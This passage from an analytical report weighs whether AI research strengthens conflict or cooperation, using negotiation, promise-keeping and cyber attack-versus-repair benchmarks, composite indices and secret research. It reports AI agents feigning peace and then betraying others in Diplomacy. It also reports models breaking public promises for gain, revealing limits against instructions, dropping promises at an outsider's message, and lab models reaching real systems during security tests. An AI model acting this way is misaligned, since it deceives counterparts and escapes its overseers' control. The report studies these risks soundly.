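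In the full game, the researchers had copies of the same model play all seven powers for ten years. They measured joint welfare by the geometric mean of the players' points, which is lower when the same total is divided less equally. Two players with 5 points each would score 5, but players with 9 and 1 would score 3. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did better than random play, but many of the other models did not.

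Mukobi and colleagues then replaced one or two of the players with exploiters. An exploiter behaved peacefully until the others had largely disarmed or three years had passed, then attacked, and finally disarmed to collect points. Even a single exploiter profited at the others' expense. The language models failed to defend themselves and kept attributing peaceful motives to the attacker long after the attack had begun. The researchers first tried instructing language models to act as exploiters, but they did much worse than a program trained on ordinary Diplomacy. So the models of 2023 could reach peaceful outcomes, but they couldn't protect them or fully exploit other players' trust.

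Players captured far fewer centres from each other than in ordinary Diplomacy, which suggests that the new rules discourage conquest. But the exploiters' success shows that the game rewards cooperation over betrayal only if the other players can punish betrayal. A developer who trained a model to earn points against trusting opponents could end up training it to betray them.

### The Concordia contest

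Concordia is a text-based environment in which a language model acts as game master and describes what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports a 2024 Concordia contest in which 25 teams entered agents. All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the code they wrote around it, such as code for memory and planning.

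| Setting | What the agents have to do |
|---|---|
| Reality show | Play small games such as Chicken and the Stag Hunt, with talks before each choice |
| Pub | Agree with friends on where to meet when tastes differ and a pub may be closed |
| Haggling | Bargain over the price of fruit |
| Labour dispute | Decide whether to strike for higher wages or go on earning |
| Two villages | Negotiate an alliance against raiders and keep their own villagers satisfied |

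The organisers hid the final scenarios and most of the other characters from the teams, so an agent had to work out what cooperation meant in an unfamiliar situation. In some scenarios, copies of the agent made up the majority and had to keep cooperation going despite a few outsiders. In others, the agent was a newcomer who had to fit in with existing customs.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five agents clearly did better than a simple baseline designed to act rationally. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The top agents differed most from the baseline in persuasive ability, while the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

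These scores are hard to count as cooperation because persuasion is prominent in them, and persuasion also helps an agent talk people into bad deals. Concordia has no matching test of aggressive ability, so its scores can't show whether models are better at cooperation or aggression. They are also a poor guide to current models. Gemma 2 was small even in 2024, and several participants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, a sign that they had adapted their agents too closely to those scenarios.

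### Finding a deal and winning one

Some newer negotiation tests compare models' results with what perfectly rational bargainers would achieve. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models bargained over supply contracts without knowing everything the other side knew.

| | Language models | Rational benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
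| Share of the possible gains, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of the possible gains after the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The models nearly always found a good deal, but lost almost a third of its value by taking too long. The test measures how much the two sides gain together, so it is a test of cooperative ability.

Many other negotiation tests measure how much one side wins. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), the seller would accept no less than $225,000, and human negotiators settled at about $230,000, halfway between the two sides' limits. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini ended up near $225,000 whether they were buying or selling, and some models playing the seller revealed their lowest price early, against instructions. These models are weak bargainers, but any price between the two limits gives the buyer and seller the same combined gain, so a model that learned to hold out for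 a better price would improve its own result without improving cooperation.

Some efforts to train better negotiators also don't show whether the models became more cooperative or more aggressive. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark with nine kinds of market, including ones with monopoly and deception, and used feedback to improve the models' results substantially. Their measures include an agent's own utility and its negotiating power. A higher score could come from finding better deals, resisting a deceptive seller, or putting more pressure on the other side. An analyst would need to know how both sides' gains changed to tell these apart.

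### Making promises and keeping them

A credible commitment depends on an agent's ability to set up a binding arrangement and its willingness to keep a promise that isn't binding. Researchers have begun to test both. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces CT-Bench, which tests the ability by having self-interested agents write their own contracts during a bargaining task. The contracts range from ordinary language to formal terms. The agents did poorly when their positions were unequal, which is a serious weakness because parties to real agreements seldom have equal power or needs.

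*M3-BENCH* (2026) includes a simpler device, a deposit that each side loses if it breaks the agreement. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points, so a deposit of more than 2 would make keeping the agreement the better choice. The benchmark also records how often agents' actions match their promises. An agent that cooperates because of a large deposit shows that it understands incentives, but it may still break its promises when it has no deposit to lose.

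*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tests propensity directly by having agents publicly announce what they will do in a one-off game, then choose freely. The researchers know every payoff, so they can identify every chance to gain by breaking a promise and see who benefits when an agent takes it. They found that leading models easily break public promises for their own gain. A one-off game is a harsh test because breaking a promise can't hurt an agent's reputation, but agents that deal with strangers online may often be in the same position.

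Agents can also fail to keep promises without being selfish. *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes agents that promise things they cannot do, for example because they lack the necessary tool. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), an agent in a simulated workplace makes a promise to one person, and someone then tells it that the promise no longer applies. Only the person who received the promise should be able to release the agent from it. Smaller models kept promises even after that person had released them, while larger models and those that reason before answering dropped promises when anyone told them directly that they no longer applied. An opponent could exploit this second mistake by sending the agent a message. The people and channels in the experiment followed a script, so the results don't show how often this would happen in practice.

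### No test of verification

There seems to be no published test of how well AI models can verify that a state or company is keeping an agreement, only proposals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that, if the technology develops favourably, rivals could use an AI system they both trust to evaluate each other's models, which might confirm compliance without revealing secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) breaks verification into smaller goals and looks for weaknesses in possible methods, but does not measure how well a model could carry them out.

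Researchers could give a model declarations about data centres, together with power records, chip purchases and satellite images, and test whether it finds breaches hidden among them. Nuclear inspectors distinguish between checking that a declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. The test would need to include both checks, since a model could confirm every listed data centre and miss one that nobody had listed.

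It would also have to count false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 declarations conceal a breach, and a model detects 9 of them but wrongly accuses 5% of the honest parties. It would make about 50 false accusations along with the 9 correct ones, and an inspector who acted on all of them could do the agreement more harm than good.

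## Does AI cyber research strengthen attack or defence more?

Researchers have often tested how well AI models break into computer systems and how well they repair them, but nobody seems to have tested how well models verify agreements. Researchers can run both the attack and repair tests on the same software. One agent tries to exploit a flaw in a program, using it to do something the owner hasn't allowed, and another tries to patch the flaw by changing the code. A computer can then check whether the attack works before and after the repair. No other conflict capability has been measured so directly against the ability that counters it.

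Defence is not the same as cooperation, however. A company can patch its server without reaching an agreement with anyone, and a state with secure networks may be more willing to attack others because it fears retaliation less. Good defences can help agreements hold, for instance by protecting an inspector's sensors from tampering. But if defence advanced faster than attack, it would only mean that one conflict capability was becoming less effective, not necessarily that anyone was better at making or keeping agreements.

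### Exploiting and patching the same flaws

Many organisations pay "bug bounties" to people who find flaws in their software. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from 40 such flaws in 25 real systems, with rewards from $10 to $30,485. Each flaw was used for three tasks, and eight agents had up to three attempts at each task.

| Task | What the agent knows about the flaw | What counts as success | Success rates |
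|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Nothing | A working attack that exposes a flaw | 0–12.5% |
| Exploit | Full details, and the result to achieve | An attack that achieves that result | 32.5–67.5% |
| Patch | Full details | The program still works and a known attack on it fails | 35–90% |

Three of the agents were commercial coding tools (Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenAI's Codex CLI with two different models). They patched 87.5–90% of the flaws but exploited only 32.5–57.5%. The other five were custom agents, simpler programs that let a model type commands, and were roughly balanced, patching 35–60% and exploiting 37.5–67.5%.

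The software around the model made much of the difference. OpenAI's o3 patched 90% of the flaws and exploited 47.5% when it ran in Codex CLI, but patched only 35% and exploited 37.5% when it ran in a custom agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tools for reading and editing files help with repairs more than with attacks. Refusals may also have lowered the attack scores of the two Codex agents, which declined 11–14% of the time for safety reasons. Refusals can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Code never refused and still patched 30 percentage points more than it exploited. If the tools are the main reason, ordinary research on coding assistants strengthened defence in this test, although it would not usually be classified as security research.

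A patch rate of 90% and an exploit rate of 47.5% don't show that defence is ahead, because the tasks differ in difficulty. A patch also passes if it stops the one attack that the researchers wrote, even if a variant would still work. And an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to fix them all. Suppose both sides know every flaw in a system, the defender patches each with a 90% chance, and the attacker can exploit each unpatched flaw with a 47.5% chance. If success on one flaw doesn't affect success on another, the attacker's chances of getting in are:

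| Flaws in the system | Without repairs | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 39% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 62% |

The repairs help a great deal, but a defender who wins nine times out of ten on any single flaw still loses most of the time on a system with 20 flaws.

The best agent of 2025 found 5 of the 40 flaws. The low detection rates matter to both sides, because attackers and defenders both have to find a flaw before they can exploit or fix it. Better detection helps whichever side acts on it first, so it is hard to count as progress for either.

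### Attack and defence at the same time

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) made AI agents compete against each other. In each of 23 contests, two teams received identical vulnerable computers, and each had 15 minutes to defend its own and attack the other's. Every team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running on the model Claude Sonnet 4, so the contests produced 46 attacks and 46 defences.

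| Result | Number out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gains initial access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patches at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patches a flaw and keeps all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender does both, and the attacker never gets in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defence is clearly ahead on the first two rows (p = 0.02), but the lead disappears once defenders also have to keep services running. Defending agents often broke something by changing settings unrelated to the flaw. The stricter measures are more realistic because a hospital, for example, needs its records system to be both secure and working.

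They may be too strict, though. Attackers got into 13 of the 46 computers but not the other 33. Only 7 of those 33 count as complete defences, because in the rest the defender had patched nothing or a service had failed at some point. The success rate of defence is therefore 15% if only complete defences count, or 72% if every computer the attackers didn't get into counts.

Balassone and colleagues describe the results under the stricter measures as near-parity, but 46 attempts are too few to establish that. When defenders have to keep services running, attackers are 4 points ahead, with a 95% confidence interval from 14 points behind to 22 points ahead. The conditions also favoured each side in some ways. Defenders started with full control of their own computer, while attackers knew only their target's address and had little time for an attack with several stages. People sometimes had to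 redirect the agents, so the contests didn't measure what the agents could do entirely on their own. Two of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the software that ran the agents, and the paper urges defenders to adopt such tools.

### Repair without a diagnosis

The patching agent in BountyBench knew what was wrong, which real defenders usually don't. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, November 2026) tests agents without that knowledge. Its 250 tasks are based on real open-source programs, into which the researchers inserted new flaws of 185 types. An agent receives the code and a description of the threats the program faces, but not the type of flaw, its location, or the number of places that need fixing. It has an hour to find and repair the problem, and it passes only if the researchers' attacks then fail and the program's normal functions still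 work.

Eleven models took the test, with four attempts per task.

| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |

The cheapest of these models costs about a fiftieth as much as the best one and succeeds nearly as often. At four cents an attempt, even a volunteer project could check its code after every change. The models also fail on different tasks, so the top three together solved 226 of the 250 at least once, compared with 198 for the best single model.

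An attacker who tries four times can see which attempt worked, but a defender with four different patches has no hidden test to show which one is sound. Reliability therefore matters more to the defender, and the figures for tasks solved at least once are less useful. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on all four attempts in only 132 tasks (53%). Repair is also harder to test than attack for the same reason. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues reviewed their checks by hand and with panels of AI judges, partly to catch patches that block one attack but not its variants.

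The 67% here and the 12.5% for detection in BountyBench don't show that defence has advanced fivefold, because the flaws, the models and the definition of success are all different. CWE-bench also has no attack score, so it shows that models can now repair many flaws without help, but not whether they would have been even better at exploiting them.

### A hardened network with no defenders

The newest evidence on attack comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated company networks to test models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. According to The Decoder, AISI estimated that the attack would take human experts about 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI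 Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke through in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

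These results show a large advance in attack, but they don't show that attack has overtaken defence. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, which could be long enough for an alert team to detect and shut out an intruder. AISI also switched off the safeguards that restrict the public versions of the models.

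The jump from no successes to all successes probably exaggerates the improvement in skill. A long attack fails if any essential step fails. In a 32-step attack with no retries, raising a model's success rate on each step from 95% to 99% raises its success rate on the whole attack from 19% to 72%. Tests with shorter or more varied tasks show a less abrupt improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30% for GPT-6 Astra on medium challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

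GPT-6 Astra has been tested on both attack and repair. It succeeded in all 11 of its completed attack runs against Zero Energy and 64% of its repairs in CWE-bench. The tasks differ, and CWE-bench counts an attempt blocked by a safety filter as a failure, whereas AISI disabled the safeguards for the Zero Energy runs. Comparing the two results would therefore tend to overstate the model's strength in attack relative to repair. Although cybersecurity is the best-measured case, no published test of the latest models yet scores attack and repair on the same systems under the same rules.

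### More flaws found than fixed

Outside the laboratory, the clearest change is the rise in known security flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. These flaws were in the code before anyone found them, so the increase could even mean that software is becoming safer, provided that maintainers fix the flaws and users install the fixes.

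According to the same report, the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, but at a constant share, the number of exploited flaws still doubles if the total doubles, in this case from roughly 700 to 1,400.

Repair is lagging behind discovery in at least one large programme. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%. The true rate may be higher if the ledger is missing some repairs, and some reports may have been too recent for anyone to act on. But a gap of that size suggests that maintainers can't keep up.

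Other parts of the software industry are repairing flaws quickly. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Officials said in early November that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

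Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Both statements could be true if AI-assisted attacks were replacing other attacks, or if victims' reports took weeks to reach the agency. The NCSC added that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and had gained speed, scale and lower costs rather than new abilities. Neither statement includes a count, so we can't tell whether attacks are growing faster or slower than repairs.

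### Should defenders build attacking agents?

Someone classifying papers by topic would count research that produces an attacking agent as conflict research. But Zhuo, Ding and colleagues argued in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (February 2026) that defenders need this research.

The argument starts from the cost of labour. A sophisticated attack used to take skilled people weeks or months, so attackers chose valuable targets, and most organisations were safe because they weren't worth attacking. AI agents remove this protection. Suppose a successful attack brings in $10,000. If skilled labour makes each attempt cost $20,000, the attacker loses money even if every attempt works. If an agent makes each attempt cost $50, the attacker profits as long as more than one in 200 works, so the agent doesn't have to be an expert hacker.

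Zhuo and colleagues then argue that developers can't prevent this by making their models refuse, because attackers can run models with downloadable weights on their own computers and train the refusals away. Defenders therefore need to know which flaws an AI attacker would use, and Zhuo and colleagues think ordinary flaw detection is not a good predictor of this. They propose tests that cover every stage of an attack, agents trained to find unknown flaws, and strict rules confining those agents to isolated, audited simulations. The agents' discoveries would be used to make patches and separate agents that can only defend, and only the patches and defensive agents would be released.

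The main danger is that attackers will use the results before defenders fix the flaws. They could obtain the agent, learn about a flaw while it waits in a maintainer's queue, or study a published patch to see what it fixes and attack everyone who hasn't installed it. The paper doesn't directly answer this objection, though it answers others, such as that attackers may be slow to adopt AI or that progress may stall. It predicts that better discovery will let defenders fix flaws sooner after they appear.

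Whether the research strengthens attack or defence more depends on how quickly repairs reach users. Suppose that, without the research, attackers would find a flaw next year and use it for 8 weeks before a repair reached users. With the research, defenders use an AI agent to find the flaw now, but the agent leaks and attackers find the flaw one week later. If the repair reaches users 4 weeks after defenders find the flaw, attackers have 3 weeks to use it, and the research has helped defence. If the repair takes 26 weeks, attackers have 25, and the research has helped attack. The break-even point is 9 weeks. A large software company may need much less time than that, but a hospital with old equipment may need more.

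Two recent developments support the objection. The software behind the attacks that the NCSC described in November was designed for defenders' red-teaming. And Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Neither case quite matches what Zhuo and colleagues propose, because they want strict isolation and would not release the attacking agents. But the cases show that tools built for defence can end up being used by attackers, and that some of the best-funded laboratories have had trouble containing their tests.

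Zhuo and colleagues say existing safeguards fail because models with restricted access can leak, or others can copy or independently rebuild them. The same could happen to their proposed restricted attacking agent, which would be more attractive to steal. Isolation and audits reduce this risk but don't remove it.

However, one strong argument for building attacking agents is that withholding the research protects nobody for long if attackers will soon have equally good agents anyway. Laboratories can also withhold particular findings, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with recent weaknesses in cryptography. The disagreement is mostly about timing, which people can measure.

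### What would settle the argument?

| Evidence | Result that would favour building attackers | Result that would favour the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Time from an AI's discovery of a flaw to an installed repair, and to the first attack | Repairs usually reach users first | Attacks often come first |
| Tools recovered from real attacks | Mostly general models and attackers' own code | Mostly agents that researchers published |
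| Repair agents trained with and without records from attacking agents | Those with the records repair many more flaws | Little difference |
| Break-ins at organisations whose software an attacking agent had checked, compared with similar organisations | Clearly fewer | No fewer |

The first row matters most, and the evidence for it is incomplete. Counts of flaws reported and fixed don't include the dates users installed the fixes, or show which flaws still awaiting repair were already known to attackers. A record of those dates would be much more informative than another total. On the second row, the NCSC's account favours the objection, although it concerns tools that were openly available.

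On present figures, repairing flaws holds defenders back more than finding them. Thousands of reported flaws are waiting for repair, so a better attacking agent would mostly add to the backlog, and funders would help defenders more by paying for repairs. The low cost of repair agents in CWE-bench suggests that this money could fix many flaws, as long as someone checks the patches. The case for attacking agents would be stronger if maintainers caught up.

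Researchers could run the experiment in the third row now. They would train two copies of a model on repair, give only one the records of an attacking agent, and test both on the 150 CWE-bench tasks that Collinear, the company behind the test, keeps private. If each copy made one attempt per task and succeeded about two-thirds of the time, a difference of less than about 11 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Researchers could detect a smaller difference by giving each copy several attempts per task and comparing the two copies task by task.

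## Can the measures be combined into one balance?

Tests of attack and repair cover one conflict capability and the ability that counters it. To judge a whole research portfolio, an analyst has to combine different kinds of evidence, such as numbers of papers, sums of money and test results. Statisticians call the combined measure a composite index. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for example, turns figures for health, education and income into one score for each country.

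### How the weights can decide the winner

Suppose an analyst calculates three ratios of conflict to cooperation for an invented field. A ratio above 1 means conflict exceeds cooperation.

| Measure | Conflict-to-cooperation ratio | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Money | 9 | 2.20 |
| Model performance | 0.6 | −0.51 |

The analyst can't simply average the ratios. Their average is about 3.4, which puts conflict far ahead. But if the analyst had divided cooperation by conflict instead, the ratios would be 2, 0.11 and 1.67, and their average of 1.26 would put cooperation ahead. Logarithms remove this inconsistency, because turning a ratio upside down changes only the sign of its logarithm. The index is then a weighted average of the logarithms:

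index = *w*₁ × ln(paper ratio) + *w*₂ × ln(money ratio) + *w*₃ × ln(performance ratio)

With equal weights, the index is +0.33, and conflict leads by a factor of about 1.4. With weights of 0.4 for papers, 0.1 for money and 0.5 for model performance, the index is −0.31, and cooperation leads by about the same factor.

Both sets of weights are defensible. One analyst might give money little weight because budgets show only what people intend to do, while another might give it more because current spending pays for future abilities. If papers and model performance split the remaining weight equally, conflict leads whenever money gets more than about 21.5% of the total.

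The weights in this index determine how large a change in one ratio matches a given change in another, though people often read them as degrees of importance. With weights of 0.4 and 0.1, doubling the paper ratio moves the index as much as a 16-fold rise in the money ratio. An analyst who chose those weights because papers seemed four times as important may not have intended that trade-off.

Some real indices are less sensitive. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) gives its three pillars weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. In its audit, the choice of weights and averaging method mattered for a few countries, mostly in the middle of the ranking. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 methods on ten fictitious countries. Most methods gave similar rankings, and the differences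 mainly affected countries with unbalanced profiles. The invented field has a very unbalanced profile, with one ratio of 9 and two below 1, so it is the kind of case in which the method matters most.

An analyst can test an index by trying many sets of weights. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) drew 500 sets at random and found an average correlation of about 0.76 between the new rankings and the original one, which it calls moderate robustness. For the three invented ratios, conflict leads under 62% of all possible sets of weights. This is not the probability that conflict is ahead, since some weights are more sensible than others.

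### One number or a table?

The case for a single index is mostly practical. The European Commission's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, written with the OECD, notes that people find one number easier to interpret than a long list, can follow it over time, and can use it to attract the attention of the press and policymakers. A funder comparing 40 fields can't study a dozen figures for each.

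Opponents of such indices object that the weights are arbitrary. The handbook adds that an index can hide a serious failing in one area and that the choice of weights can become a political dispute. Such a dispute seems likely here, since a defence ministry could prefer weights that make its spending look harmless, and a peace charity could prefer weights that make its field look neglected.

An average also lets one measure cancel another. With equal weights, a field with a paper ratio of 0.1 and a money ratio of 10 gets an index of zero, and so does a field in which both ratios are 1. A funder would want to treat the two fields differently, because the first field's imbalance suggests either that its cooperation researchers are publishing a great deal on very little money or that much of its conflict research is secret. Using only the worst measure would prevent the cancelling, but the invented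 field would then score 9 for conflict regardless of its results for papers and models. A United Nations expert group faced a similar choice in 2026 when it looked for measures of progress beyond economic output. It presented a table of separate indicators (a dashboard) rather than a composite index.

The table is better than a combined score for comparing conflict and cooperation, because the main question is which side is ahead, and the choice of weights alone can decide the answer. However, campaigners can quote only the row that suits them, and readers will weigh the rows in their own unstated ways. An analyst can reduce both problems by also publishing the weights at which the lead changes, such as the 21.5% for money.

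### Effects that counts of work can miss

Even with perfect labels, the balance would omit the effects of general-purpose research. Suppose that each year, research aimed at cooperation adds 3 points to models' cooperative ability, research aimed at conflict adds 2 points to their conflict ability, and general-purpose research adds 5 points to cooperation and 10 to conflict. Counting only the targeted research would put cooperation ahead by 3 points to 2, although conflict ability would actually grow more, by 12 points compared with 8 for cooperation.

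Some evidence suggests that general research matters this much. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models generally had more knowledge useful for cyberattacks, and BountyBench's commercial coding tools were much better at repair than its simpler agents. Military priorities can also influence general research without changing its subject. Gao and Ding interpret their Estonian results as supporting the view that such pressures often enter a research system through neighbouring technical abilities. Analysts therefore have to use tests of models to estimate how much general progress contributes, and report that estimate separately.

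Counting also gives every paper equal weight, though a few may matter more than all the rest. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, would be a single entry under "neither". Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The US National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to newer encryption immediately. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, also quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two widely used methods. These few results changed the plans of governments and large companies, but a count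 of published papers would include none of them.

A larger random sample does not help much if a few papers have most of the effect. If ten papers out of 100,000 did, a sample of 3,000 would contain none of them about 74% of the time. The analyst would need a separate list of important results, chosen by experts or by later citations, although the experts will disagree and the citations will come late.

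Delays cause a different error. Kalluri and colleagues found that computer-vision patents typically follow the papers they cite by three or four years, and ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer. Suppose there is as much research on conflict as on cooperation, and both grow by 20% a year, but conflict research takes one year to have an effect and cooperation research takes six, perhaps because states have to negotiate before they can use it. In any given year, conflict research would have about 2.5 times as much effect, because the cooperation research taking effect would be five years older, from when the field was much smaller.

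The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can, so a discovery made in 2026 could expose messages from years earlier. Nobody knows the right delay for most research, so an analyst should calculate the balance with several delays, such as one, three and six years, and check whether the lead changes.

### When the wording changes

A measure based on words can change while the work stays the same. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, uses software to sort its awards into more than 300 spending categories based on their text. In 2025 it told staff to request new versions of some applications with language about diversity, equity and inclusion removed. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) followed 37,790 continuing awards through this change.

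In the category for minority health research, 99.4% of projects with unchanged summaries stayed. Only 15.7% stayed if the summary no longer named a racial or ethnic population, although these projects kept their funding. Reviewers who could not see the projects' category status looked at 50 randomly chosen projects that had dropped out this way and judged that 42 had met the category's definition the year before.

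A more accurate classifier wouldn't have prevented the drop. The reviewers also compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects and found that 63 of the new ones, read alone, no longer met the definition. In 49 cases, the new summary described the aims concerning the population differently. Some of the research may also have changed, but the summaries can't show whether it did.

NIH asked for the edits for reasons unrelated to its spending count, but an index of conflict and cooperation would give people a direct reason to edit. Suppose again that 500 of 100,000 papers are about cooperation and 1,000 are about conflict. If funders began to reward cooperation, and researchers added a convincing sentence about it to just 0.5% of the remaining papers, the cooperation count would almost double. A defence ministry could also raise the count by describing a surveillance project as a way to monitor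 ceasefires.

Researchers may change their wording without being told to. *Science under Threat?* (2026) compared economists at American universities that depend heavily on federal money with economists at universities that depend on it less. Economists at the more dependent universities reduced their use of politically sensitive words, even in research that acknowledged no federal funding, which the study takes as a sign of self-censorship. Its estimates from full texts are in the same direction for the papers that use such words most, but most of these estimates are imprecise.

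Funding can also change what researchers propose more than what they publish. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared projects funded by the European Union and NIH with the resulting papers. Funders' strategies clearly changed the projects but had a more moderate effect on the papers. The study attributes this to constraints on how health research works. Some applicants may also have described their existing plans in the funder's new terms. Either way, a rise in grants for cooperation would not guarantee an equal rise in research on it.

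Xie and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They followed the same projects through successive versions of their text and compared the summaries with records kept for other purposes, such as clinical trial enrolment. For AI research, the equivalent records would be released code, datasets, patents and the names of organisations that use the work. These are harder to rewrite than an abstract, though many projects will have none of them.

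### Research that nobody publishes

Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their cryptographic findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. An analyst therefore can't count this work, judge its quality or measure how long it took to have an effect.

The results that a company withholds are also unlikely to resemble the ones it publishes. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of the cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, whereas the weaknesses that the companies withheld in December do affect cryptography in use. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", and treating published work as a fair sample of all work would give a biased answer.

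Governments keep far more research secret, and a few of the totals are public. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists $58.7 billion for classified programmes in the 2027 American request for defence research, development and testing. That is 17% of the $343.7 billion requested, compared with 25% of actual spending in 2025, although the classified amount would rise by two-thirds. The share falls only because the request includes $124.9 billion that depends on a special law, none of it listed as classified. Without that money, the classified share is 27%. *Classified Funding in the FY 2010 Defense Budget Request* (Harrison, 2009) reports a share of 22% in the 2010 request.

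These figures cover every technology, so the secret share of military AI research could be much higher or lower. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) warns that visible totals may leave out classified programmes that the budget does not label as classified. It adds that an unspecified part of the money goes to intelligence agencies. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending* puts the part of the Air Force's 2027 budget that passes through to other agencies at $52.3 billion.

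Other records have similar gaps. Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) describes a Pentagon count of its own AI projects that left out the classified ones. Patents could help show how people use research, but they are incomplete too. The Federation of American Scientists reported that 5,792 American secrecy orders on inventions were in force in September 2018, and that the government had not released the criteria for imposing them.

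An analyst who can't observe the hidden work can still calculate how much difference it could make. If *c* is conflict's share of visible work and *h* is the hidden share of all work, conflict's true share lies between two bounds:

lowest share = (1 − *h*) × *c*

highest share = (1 − *h*) × *c* + *h*

The lower bound is calculated as if all the hidden work were cooperation, and the upper bound as if it were all conflict. Suppose 600 of 1,000 visible projects are about cooperation and 400 are about conflict.

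| Hidden share of all work | Lowest share for conflict | Highest share for conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 10% | 36% | 46% |
| 25% | 30% | 55% |
| 50% | 20% | 70% |

Conflict could be ahead once the hidden share exceeds one-sixth, or about 17%. A bigger visible lead is harder to overturn. In the invented field with a ratio of 9, conflict received 90% of visible money. Even if all the hidden money went to cooperation, cooperation would be ahead only if more than 44% of all money were hidden.

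Assumptions about the hidden work can narrow the bounds. With a quarter of the work hidden, the 60:40 lead for cooperation reverses only if more than 80% of the hidden projects are about conflict. That is plausible for classified military research but far from certain. Secret research can also help people trust each other. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a form of public-key encryption in 1973, and Britain kept it secret until 1997. Strangers now use public-key encryption to exchange messages and payments safely. The bounds count every project equally, so they are too narrow if the hidden results are the most important ones.

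### A study that researchers could run now

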